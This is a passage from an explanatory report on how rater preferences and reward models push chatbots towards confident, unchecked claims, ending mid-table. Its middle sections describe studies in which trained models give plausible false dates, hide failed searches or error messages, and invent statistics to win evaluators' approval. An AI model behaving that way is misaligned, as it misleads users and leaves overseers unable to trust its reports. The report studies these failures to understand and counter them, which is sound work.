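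The study separates the number of citations in an answer from their diversity. Diversity is the entropy

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites eight papers once each has a diversity of 3. One that cites a single paper eight times has a diversity of 0, although both contain eight citations. The model estimates the effect of each measure with the other held fixed, and also allows for the length of the answers and for how much of their content is unique.

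The table shows the SciArena results for the researchers and for four language models that judged the same pairs. Each figure is the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on that measure grows by one standard deviation.

| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | not significant |
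| Qwen | +6.2 | not significant |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 |

The people in ResearchQA showed the same pattern more strongly, with +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number. They also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citations did not match the reference list. The estimates from 169 comparisons are less certain than those from 12,249.

The LLM judges saw only the two answers and could not open any source. On ResearchQA, they did not share human raters' strong dislike of mismatched or numerous citations. Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured longer answers there, but Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a reward model, did not.

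Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists but left the answers unchanged. When they scrambled the words in titles or replaced publication years with wrong ones, all four judges became less likely to choose an answer with altered references, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. They also swapped the web addresses between references, so that titles led to the wrong pages. This may be the worst of these faults for a reader who wants to follow a reference, but it lowered the judges' preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of them.

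Wrong years in the past also put the judges off more than years in the future, even though future years are obviously impossible. The judges may remember when well-known papers came out. They reacted to damaged references even though they couldn't check whether any paper supported the answer.

### How often do people open the sources?

People say they want sources for certain claims. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 participants pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which one needed a citation more. Across the 2,596 usable pairs, participants chose medical sentences more often than those in any other category. They chose sentences containing numbers 62% of the time, so readers tend to want a source for a claim like the year a lighthouse opened.

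People rarely open the sources cited in AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates for some searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed web browsing by 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with a summary (26% against 16%).

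The true rate of clicks on sources may be somewhat higher, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three in each summary. They also collected the result pages in April, after the searches, so some summaries may have changed by then. Most importantly, these people were searching for their own purposes, and nobody had asked them to judge accuracy.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), twelve students put questions to nine chatbots, with no instructions about using references. Although they had to evaluate the accuracy of the answers, they did not open most of the sources. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, and the students hovered over about 22% of those and clicked about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with poorer references. Twelve students are too few to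 give a reliable rate, and someone who already knows the answer has less need to click.

### Do raters reward checking, or signs of it?

The findings on citation numbers conflict less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues hold source diversity fixed, so extra citations largely repeat sources that an answer already cites, and readers may find them a nuisance. Miroyan and colleagues counted citations without separating out diversity, so an answer that drew on more sources would usually score higher on both citation count and diversity, which Hou and colleagues measured separately.

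Adding the two effects suggests, roughly, that an answer one standard deviation ahead on both measures would gain about 5 points in ResearchQA (11.7 − 6.5), which fits the voting in Search Arena. In SciArena it would lose about 1.7 points (1.8 − 3.5), so some conflict remains. This may be because the readers differ, with researchers seeing a long string of references as padding and members of the public seeing it as diligence, though neither study tested this.

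More broadly, raters may reward signs of checking more reliably than checking itself. The near-equal weights for supporting and irrelevant citations fit this explanation well, as do the low click rates. The penalty for mismatched references also fits, because a reader can spot a missing entry in the list without opening any papers. Assertive wording works similarly, as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

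Some results count against the idea that people prefer answers because they have more citations. YouChat received the highest usefulness ratings in Liu and colleagues' study, although citations fully supported only 11.1% of its sentences. The researchers who voted in SciArena preferred answers with fewer citations. In another part of Search Arena, answers based on a search did well even though voters could see no citations.

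For that test, Miroyan and colleagues entered the same Gemini model with and without web search in a general chatbot comparison, where users do not expect a search, and switched off its inline citations. The version with search won 143 of 544 comparisons, lost 156 and tied 245, and the overall difference was not significant. But on factual questions, voters significantly preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). The researchers attribute this to the precise dates, names and statistics in its answers.

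An answer based on a search can therefore win votes even if it shows no sign of the search. But a model can also invent a precise date. The explanation holds up best when limited to the claim that raters respond to what they can see in an answer, and that checking helps when it changes the text in a way they like. If checking replaces "1871" with a statement that the records give no opening date, the answer may well lose the vote.

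Most of this evidence is correlational, and Miroyan and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both warn against reading it as cause and effect. Nobody assigned citations to answers at random, so a model that attaches many irrelevant links may also give fuller or better organised answers, and voters may have liked those. The votes do not record who opened a link or whether a losing claim was true, and citation counts do not show whether the model consulted a page before making its claim.

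A cleaner experiment would show human raters identical text with supporting citations, irrelevant citations or none, assigned at random. Hou and colleagues came close when they altered reference lists, but they used language models as judges in that experiment. Until someone runs it with people, the evidence that an irrelevant citation itself makes raters prefer an answer is only suggestive.

### The wait for an answer

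Searching takes time, and users might resent the wait. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each reply from the same model, GPT-4o. The system only delayed showing the text, so a longer wait did nothing to improve the reply.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated them as less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 versus 6.44). The delay had no significant effect on trust. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% thought it meant the model was thinking or processing, so people can mistake a pause for a sign of care. The effects are small, and the researchers excluded 63 people whose replies took too long for their group, which slightly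 weakens the randomisation.

By contrast, people who talked with virtual characters in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) rated slower ones as less competent and were less willing to interact with them again. People may expect a quick reply in conversation but tolerate a pause when they have asked for help with a piece of writing. Tan and colleagues used writing and advice tasks, so their experiment does not show how long people would willingly wait for a fact such as the date of a lighthouse. They suggest that a delay on a factual question could look like incompetence or a fault.

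In many rating studies, raters do not wait for answers. Hosking and colleagues and Liu and colleagues collected the answers first and showed raters the finished text. Search time therefore could not affect the ratings, and impatience cannot explain a preference for unchecked answers. Preference data collected this way also do not measure how long a user would have waited for a checked answer. Live voters in Search Arena, however, may have noticed which model was slower.

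## How does training turn a rater's preference into a model's habit?

Developers fit a reward model to raters' votes, then train the chatbot to score well on that model. This two-step procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. One vote for a false lighthouse date has almost no effect on the chatbot, but many such votes can change it. Both steps have standard formulas, so we can calculate how far a mild preference among raters could shift a model.

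### From votes to a score

Reward models typically rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that has the same form as the one behind the Search Arena analysis. Each answer has a reward, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Solving for the difference gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

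The right-hand side is the log-odds of preference. If raters split evenly, the reward gap is 0. If they choose A 73% of the time, it is 1, and at 88% it is 2.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, set out the usual way to fit such a model. For each pair of answers, the training loss is

−ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where R is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score. If one kind of answer beats another in 59% of comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the gap in scores equals the log-odds of 59%. A wider gap would fit the 59% better but cost more on the other 41%.

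Here is a constructed example with invented numbers. Raters compare pairs of answers to questions like the one about the Port Ellery lighthouse. In each pair, one answer gives a plausible false date and the other correctly reports that the available records do not give the date. The raters check the sources for 10% of pairs. They choose the false answer 65% of the time when they do not check and 5% of the time when they do. Overall, the false answer wins

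0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.585 + 0.005 = 0.59

or 59% of comparisons. The reward gap in its favour is ln(0.59/0.41), about 0.36.

The checks lower the false answer's win rate by only six points, from 65% to 59%. More careful checking would barely help. Even if the raters who checked never chose the false answer, it would still win 58.5% of comparisons. What matters is how many pairs they check. If q is the share of pairs checked, the false answer wins

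0.65(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.65 − 0.60q

of the time. This falls below one half when q exceeds 0.25, so the preference reverses once raters check more than a quarter of the pairs.

### From a score to a habit

If training only maximised the score, it could push a chatbot towards strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. So developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

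Suppose the chatbot chooses between only the two answers in the example. It gives the false date with probability p₀ before training and p afterwards. Training looks for the p that maximises

p·r_F + (1 − p)·r_H − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

where r_F is the reward for the false date and r_H the reward for the honest report. The first two terms are the average reward, and the rest is the penalty. At the best value of p, a slightly larger p would gain exactly as much reward as it cost in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero expresses this condition and gives

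ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + (r_F − r_H)/β

Training therefore shifts the log-odds of the false answer by the reward gap divided by β. With β = 0.1, the gap of 0.364 becomes a shift of 3.64. A model that starts at even odds (log-odds of 0) ends at odds of e^3.64, or about 38 to 1. The chatbot then gives the false date about 97% of the time, although raters chose it in only 59% of comparisons.

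The table repeats the calculation for other rates of checking.

| Pairs that raters check | Comparisons the false answer wins | Reward gap | Odds of the false answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | +0.62 | 488 to 1 |
| 10% | 59% | +0.36 | 38 to 1 |
| 20% | 53% | +0.12 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | even |
| 30% | 47% | −0.12 | 1 to 3.3 |
| 40% | 41% | −0.36 | 1 to 38 |

Near the threshold, a small change in the raters' diligence produces a large change in the model. The size of the effect depends on β. With β = 1 and even starting odds, the chatbot would give the false date 59% of the time, as often as raters chose it, and any smaller β exaggerates their preference. The result also depends on how often the model gave the false date before training. With β = 0.1, a model that started at one time in ten would end up giving it about 81% of the time.

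In real training, a chatbot has far more than two possible answers, a reward model learns the raters' average only roughly, and developers may stop before the model reaches the optimum. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a more general result about sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that affirm a user's beliefs. To a first approximation, sycophancy increases if the starting model's sycophantic answers have a higher average reward than its other answers. The same condition would apply to stating dates without checking them. Many such dates are true and deserve their high scores, so a reward model that cannot distinguish true dates from false ones will reward unchecked dates in general.

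There is less evidence that this happens in practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that studies showing more sycophancy after RLHF are mostly observational and often leave it unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or the combination of the two is responsible.

### What reward models do with doubt

Researchers can test a reward model directly by changing an answer's wording and comparing the scores. Two 2024 studies did this with reward models that are now old.

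Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an openly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's") 0.82, and hedged ones ("I think it's") −1.86. If these scores are Bradley–Terry rewards, the gap between the plain and hedged averages means that the plain opening would win 99.7% of comparisons.

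The tendency is much weaker in the preference data behind this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They had no preference for emphatic wording, which was also slightly more common in rejected texts. The reward model may have exaggerated the raters' mild dislike of hedging. But the test used replies that stop before naming a city, which are unlike most text that raters compare, so their scores may be a poor guide to how the model scores complete answers.

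These raters disliked expressions of doubt but did not favour declarations of certainty. Readers may treat plain and emphatic statements much the same. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people similar openings and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. The participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. A chatbot that stops hedging can therefore sound certain to its users even without emphatic wording. The older GPT-3 models in the study fit this account. The original version and the one trained on example answers hedged more often than they used emphatic wording, while the version trained with RLHF did the opposite.

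Leng and colleagues tested how reward models respond to stated confidence by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from a standard test set. When two copies of an answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the copy with high confidence (7 to 10) above the one with low confidence (0 to 3). This happened both for answers marked in the test set as better and for those marked as worse. When the researchers trained chatbots against ordinary reward models, accuracy generally improved but calibration got worse.

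They also tried two remedies. The first retrains the reward model so that high confidence earns more on preferred answers and less on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score for the answer without its confidence line, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points if the answer scores one point above the average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below. In one test on school mathematics problems, the first remedy reduced calibration error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

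Both remedies teach a chatbot to be confident when its answer resembles those that raters prefer, without checking it against an answer key. If raters prefer false dates, the chatbot could learn to be confident about them. Calibration measured against the correct answers still improved on the researchers' six test sets, so the reward models' scores evidently matched correctness well enough to be useful there.

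More recent reward models also penalise doubt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) starts from the ranking that a sound reward model should produce:

r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

Every model tested significantly favoured a direct wrong answer over a hedged wrong one, although a hedge should make a wrong answer slightly better and a correct answer slightly worse. The models' accuracy at picking the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. In the lighthouse case, such a model would tend to score "It opened in 1871" above "It may have opened in 1871", although both are wrong and only the second shows the user that the date is uncertain.

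Intervening on the internal signal that separates hedged from direct answers reduced this bias in the study. The models then scored hedged answers higher where they had previously ranked a wrong answer first, and direct answers higher where they had ranked the pair correctly. This suggests that a reward model can contain usable information about its own reliability that its ordinary scores don't reflect.

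LLM judges face the same problem when they are given only the text. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes test pairs in which the false answer has some sign of authority or certainty. In one pair, about leaving a phone charging past 100%, the correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the false one cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as documenting that phones die. A judge that does not look for the paper can rely only on the wording and what it learned about phones in training. In another pair, the false answer calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death. The study labels the correct answer as hedged, but it is a plain statement, so the pair compares plain wording with emphatic wording.

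### What if the rater sees only part of the work?

A chatbot may search five pages, find nothing, and still name a year. A rater who sees only the year does not know that the search found nothing. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards in such cases.

In the theory, the full record of what the model did, including searches and error messages, has a true value to the rater, G. The rater sees only part of that record and forms a belief about the rest, and G_obs is the value the rater expects under that belief. The rater's votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula with G_obs in place of G, so with unlimited votes a standard reward model learns G_obs, up to a constant. Training then favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, which measures how good the work looks to the rater.

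Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot has searched for the lighthouse's opening date and found nothing. A true date is worth 10 to the rater, a false date −10, and an honest report of the failed search 4. A guess would be right one time in ten, so its true average value is

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8

The honest report is much better. But the rater cannot see the failed search and believes that 80% of such plainly stated dates are correct. To this rater, the guess is worth

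0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

This is more than 4, so training favours the guess. It would favour the honest report only if the rater believed that fewer than 70% of such dates were correct.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The trained behaviour looks better to the rater than the best possible behaviour would, and the rater overestimates its value by more. In their example, an assistant that installs software learns to hide the error messages from a failed installation. "Deceptive" here refers to the false beliefs that the behaviour systematically produces and doesn't imply intention.

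The other failure Lang and colleagues predict is overjustification, which happens when a rater trusts the model too little. The model gives up something useful to reduce how much the rater underestimates its work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work to an adviser and leaves no time to plan the next step. A chatbot could do the same by surrounding a correct date with a long account of its searches, which would reassure a suspicious rater but waste the time of a user who only wanted the date.

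Their theorem says that at least one of these failures must occur under certain conditions. What the rater sees must depend only on what happened, with no randomness. The trained behaviour must be the best by apparent value but not by true value, and the truly best behaviour must not also be the best by apparent value. The argument is short. For any behaviour,

average apparent value − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

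The trained behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behaviour, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so either the overestimate has risen or the underestimate has fallen. A rise in the overestimate, together with the higher apparent value, is called deceptive inflation. A fall in the underestimate, together with the lower true value, is called overjustification.

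The theorem also covers methods that train a model directly on the votes without a separate reward model. It does not establish how large the failures will be, and it assumes an idealised rater who acts on a consistent belief. A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the model behaved would judge it correctly on average. In the example, such a rater would know that these guesses are usually wrong and value them at −8. Lang and colleagues also ran four small simulations in which standard RLHF failed to produce the best behaviour. When they built the rater's belief into the training, it produced the best behaviour in three of the four.

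### Does preference training raise approval without raising correctness?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this kind of effect in people. They had a language model answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choices. They used RLHF to train one version against a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to public votes on chatbot answers. They also trained a separate model to write programs, and based its reward on whether the programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people usually judged programs with a few simple tests.

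The researchers then asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training. For the passage questions, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was correct. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which version of a model had produced an output, and the researchers paid them more for correct judgments.

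| Training | Change in human approval | Wrong judgments by evaluators | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The figures in the last column come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators of the passage questions used the full three minutes for both versions, so they probably did not put in less effort after training.

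Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence for wrong answers, but the trained version did it more convincingly. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also contradicted itself less often and was better at choosing real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer.

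As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness. The models became more correct, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs might explain much of the effect. The reward models for the passage questions were not given the passages, and the model in training was given only the beginning of each one. In a comparison with the originals, GPT-4o rated about 86–88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The model therefore could not learn to answer most questions correctly, though it could still learn to argue more persuasively.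 When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same option for almost every question.

They then repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages accounted for most of the gain. But accuracy still did not fall as reward rose, as it had originally.

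Wen and his co-authors reply in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They say common training software often shortens text in this way. They deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check a long source for every answer. They still regard the result as an example of unintended deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented the training as standard practice.

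In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three kinds of training and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody has shown whether their corrected model would mislead people less. They also accept that training for human approval can create incentives to mislead. But their result changes what the original experiment can establish. Its reward model had never seen the passage, much like a rater who never opens the source, and training against it made false answers more persuasive. The experiment offers little evidence on how often reward models in commercial training lack the source in this way.

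### Have developers moved beyond raw preferences?

Besides raw human votes, a developer can base rewards on a rubric applied by an LLM judge, an answer key, or a grader that checks each claim. If these methods now dominate, older experiments with human votes may overstate the problem.

Some published training rewards do not depend on what raters like. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses one that works like the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. It needs a trustworthy answer key, and it subtracts λ points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". The paper suggests λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, where answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model is about 99% confident.

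Graders that check separate claims can work without a single correct answer, but a model can exploit them by qualifying everything it writes, leaving nothing definite to mark wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, discourages this by penalising excessive hedging. It allows more uncertain phrases in longer descriptions, and each one beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by about 39%. The penalty may suit image descriptions, where the model can see the evidence. On a question with no recorded answer, a similar penalty could discourage honest doubt if the allowance were too small.

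A rubric does not guarantee that honest answers score higher, either. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a date it accepts, −1 for a date it catches as false, and 0.3 for an honest report that the records do not give the date. If the grader catches a share c of false dates, a false date earns 1 − 2c on average, so the honest report scores higher only if c is over 35%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a grader that rarely looks anything up can reward the same habit as raters who rarely check.

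Ghafouri and colleagues extend their criticism of preference data to any method that treats human judgments as the truth, including some that train models on written principles rather than raw votes. But their evidence comes from ratings of values and harm, and they accept that raters may have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. With the lighthouse date, the main problem is that the raters lack the evidence to check it.

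There is public evidence that user approval has played some part in commercial products. Lang and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to train models on user feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Chandna and colleagues say that optimising for user feedback has already created incentives to mislead in products people use. They distinguish user feedback from that of paid annotators, who follow instructions and may have more time to check.

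Models still state many errors plainly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge and only 2.1% were assertive. The typical error was therefore a plain statement, the style that scored highest in Zhou and colleagues' test. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of right ones), but 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were also wrong. Overall, wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These figures come from finished models, so they cannot show how much of the habit comes from preference training and how much from the plain statements in ordinary text.

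To repeat the Bradley–Terry calculation for a commercial chatbot, an outsider would need to know how often its raters or graders checked sources, how they scored an honest admission that the records don't contain the answer, and how strongly training held the model to its starting point. The studies discussed here don't give those figures for any current commercial model. The published methods show that a developer can set rewards so that a model does not gain reward by making unverified claims, but not how much weight any particular company gives to such rewards.

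## What changes when the rater can see the evidence?

A rater who doesn't know when the Port Ellery lighthouse opened can still tell whether a passage about it gives the year 1874. In evidence-backed answering, the model supplies a passage along with its claim, so the rater can compare the two instead of researching the question. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built early systems of this kind in 2021 and 2022. More recent work replaces the rater with a program that finds its own evidence.

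### WebGPT: a browser and a list of quotations

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The system worked in five steps:

1. The model read a summary of the question, its past actions and the visible part of the current page.
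2. It issued a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or finding a phrase.
3. When it came to a useful passage, it could quote it, and the system stored the extract with the page's title and domain.
4. Browsing ended when the model chose to stop or reached a limit on actions or on the total length of its quotations.
5. The model wrote an answer from the question and the stored quotations.

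The model first learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each source was, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and gave an overall verdict. They did not have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. In the instructions, unsupported information came first among the criteria for the verdict, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question.

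Even with the quotations, a comparison took about ten minutes on average. Two raters agreed 73% of the time. For most of the project, raters had to complete the detailed steps in only a tenth of comparisons.

Only the overall verdict went into training. The reward model took the question and the answer with its references, and scored the answer on the Bradley–Terry scale. Nakano and colleagues used this score for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and, separately, to select the best of up to 64 generated answers, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Raters preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for an answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning. The main system therefore used selection alone.

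Raters preferred the model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. In another test, new raters saw the model's answers without citations and preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. The researchers did not directly measure hallucinations on the ELI5 questions, because raters found subtle ones hard to spot.

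### GopherCite: one claim, one quotation

DeepMind's GopherCite did less browsing and gave raters less to read. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They sent each question to Google and gave the model long stretches of the resulting pages. The model wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from it. While the model was writing the quotation, the software allowed only text that matched the page exactly, so the model could not invent a passage.

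The model could still attach a real passage to a claim that the passage did not support. When asked for the day the pubs ran dry in a poem called "9-3", it answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lyrics that contain no date. The format also put the claim before the quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the claim was based on the quotation. Some of these quotations may therefore have been after-the-fact citations, even though the model was given the pages before it answered.

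Raters answered two questions about each answer before choosing the one they preferred:

- An answer was **plausible** if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation.
- It was **supported** if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. A rater who needed more information, or who knew that the answer was false, had to mark it unsupported.

The answer about the pubs was plausible but unsupported. Another answer was supported by its quotation but did not answer the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the model replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside.

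The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer the rater preferred and whether an answer was both supported and plausible. Its training loss was the average of the losses on these two tasks. Like the raters, it received the quotation without the rest of the page. The table shows how often raters judged answers both supported and plausible on two small sets of questions, 115 factual ones from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5.

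| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer after supervised training | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| First answer after reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best system, with the reward model choosing among many answers | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Human reference answer with its evidence | 83.5% | – |

The margins of error are six to eight points, so the best system's result on Natural Questions is close to the human one.

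GopherCite could also abstain, replying "I don't know" when the reward model's score for the chosen answer fell below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, over 90% of its answers were supported and plausible on Natural Questions, and over 80% on ELI5. This threshold worked better than one based on the probability that the answering model assigned to its own text.

Abstention removes good answers as well as bad ones. For every 100 Natural Questions, the system that always answers gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. With abstention it gives about 63 good and 7 bad, so it avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones. If a good answer earns one point and a bad answer loses one, abstention lowers the total from 60 to 56. If a bad answer loses three points, as it might for a medical question, abstention raises the total from 20 to 42. The trade-off is better on ELI5, where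 abstention avoids 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones.

### Supported but false

Even if a rater judges perfectly whether a source supports an answer, the source may be wrong. Menick and colleagues found that raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers on TruthfulQA supported and plausible, but only 22.4% true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

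The original Gopher model, which cited nothing, gave true answers 31.0% of the time. It gave informative answers less often than GopherCite (82.2% compared with 96.9%), so part of the difference in truthfulness comes from GopherCite's readiness to answer. The requirement to quote a source also contributed. Few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model has little to quote for the true answer. A model would have the same difficulty supporting an accurate report that the harbour authority's page gives no opening date, because no single passage shows that a date is missing.

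WebGPT scored much higher on the same test, at 75%. Its raters had to consider whether sources were trustworthy, whereas GopherCite used pages regardless of their origin. The systems also differed in their models, their browsing and the length of their answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the instructions to raters. WebGPT sometimes relied on poor sources too, and told one questioner that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

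### When a program finds the evidence

Reinforcement learning requires scores for thousands of practice answers, and paying a person to verify one long answer costs an estimated $4. Automated methods such as VeriScore verify answers in three steps instead. A language model splits the answer into single claims, a search finds documents relevant to each claim, and a language model checks whether the documents support it.

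Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A correctly formatted answer earns

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F the number that the documents support. B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the one the model gave before training, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count.

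The first term rewards accuracy. An answer with 20 supported claims and 5 unsupported ones scores 20/26, or 0.77, and removing the unsupported claims raises this to 20/21, or 0.95. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also penalises very short answers, since a single supported claim scores only 0.5.

The researchers trained versions with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a version's answer over the original model's.

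| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
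| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model, trained for accuracy and quality with no weight on detail, made about half as many unsupported claims as before and somewhat more supported ones. No human checked these results. The researchers used different models for training and testing, but both stages relied on VeriScore.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed a simpler reward. The grader compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives

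r = 1 if it finds no contradiction, and r = 0 otherwise.

An answer gets no reward if the documents contradict even one of its claims, so adding true claims to it doesn't help. The grader is also two to four times as fast as one that checks each claim. The table compares this binary reward with others on Qwen3-8B, a small, openly available reasoning model. The last column gives the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge rates general helpfulness.

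| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| LLM judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
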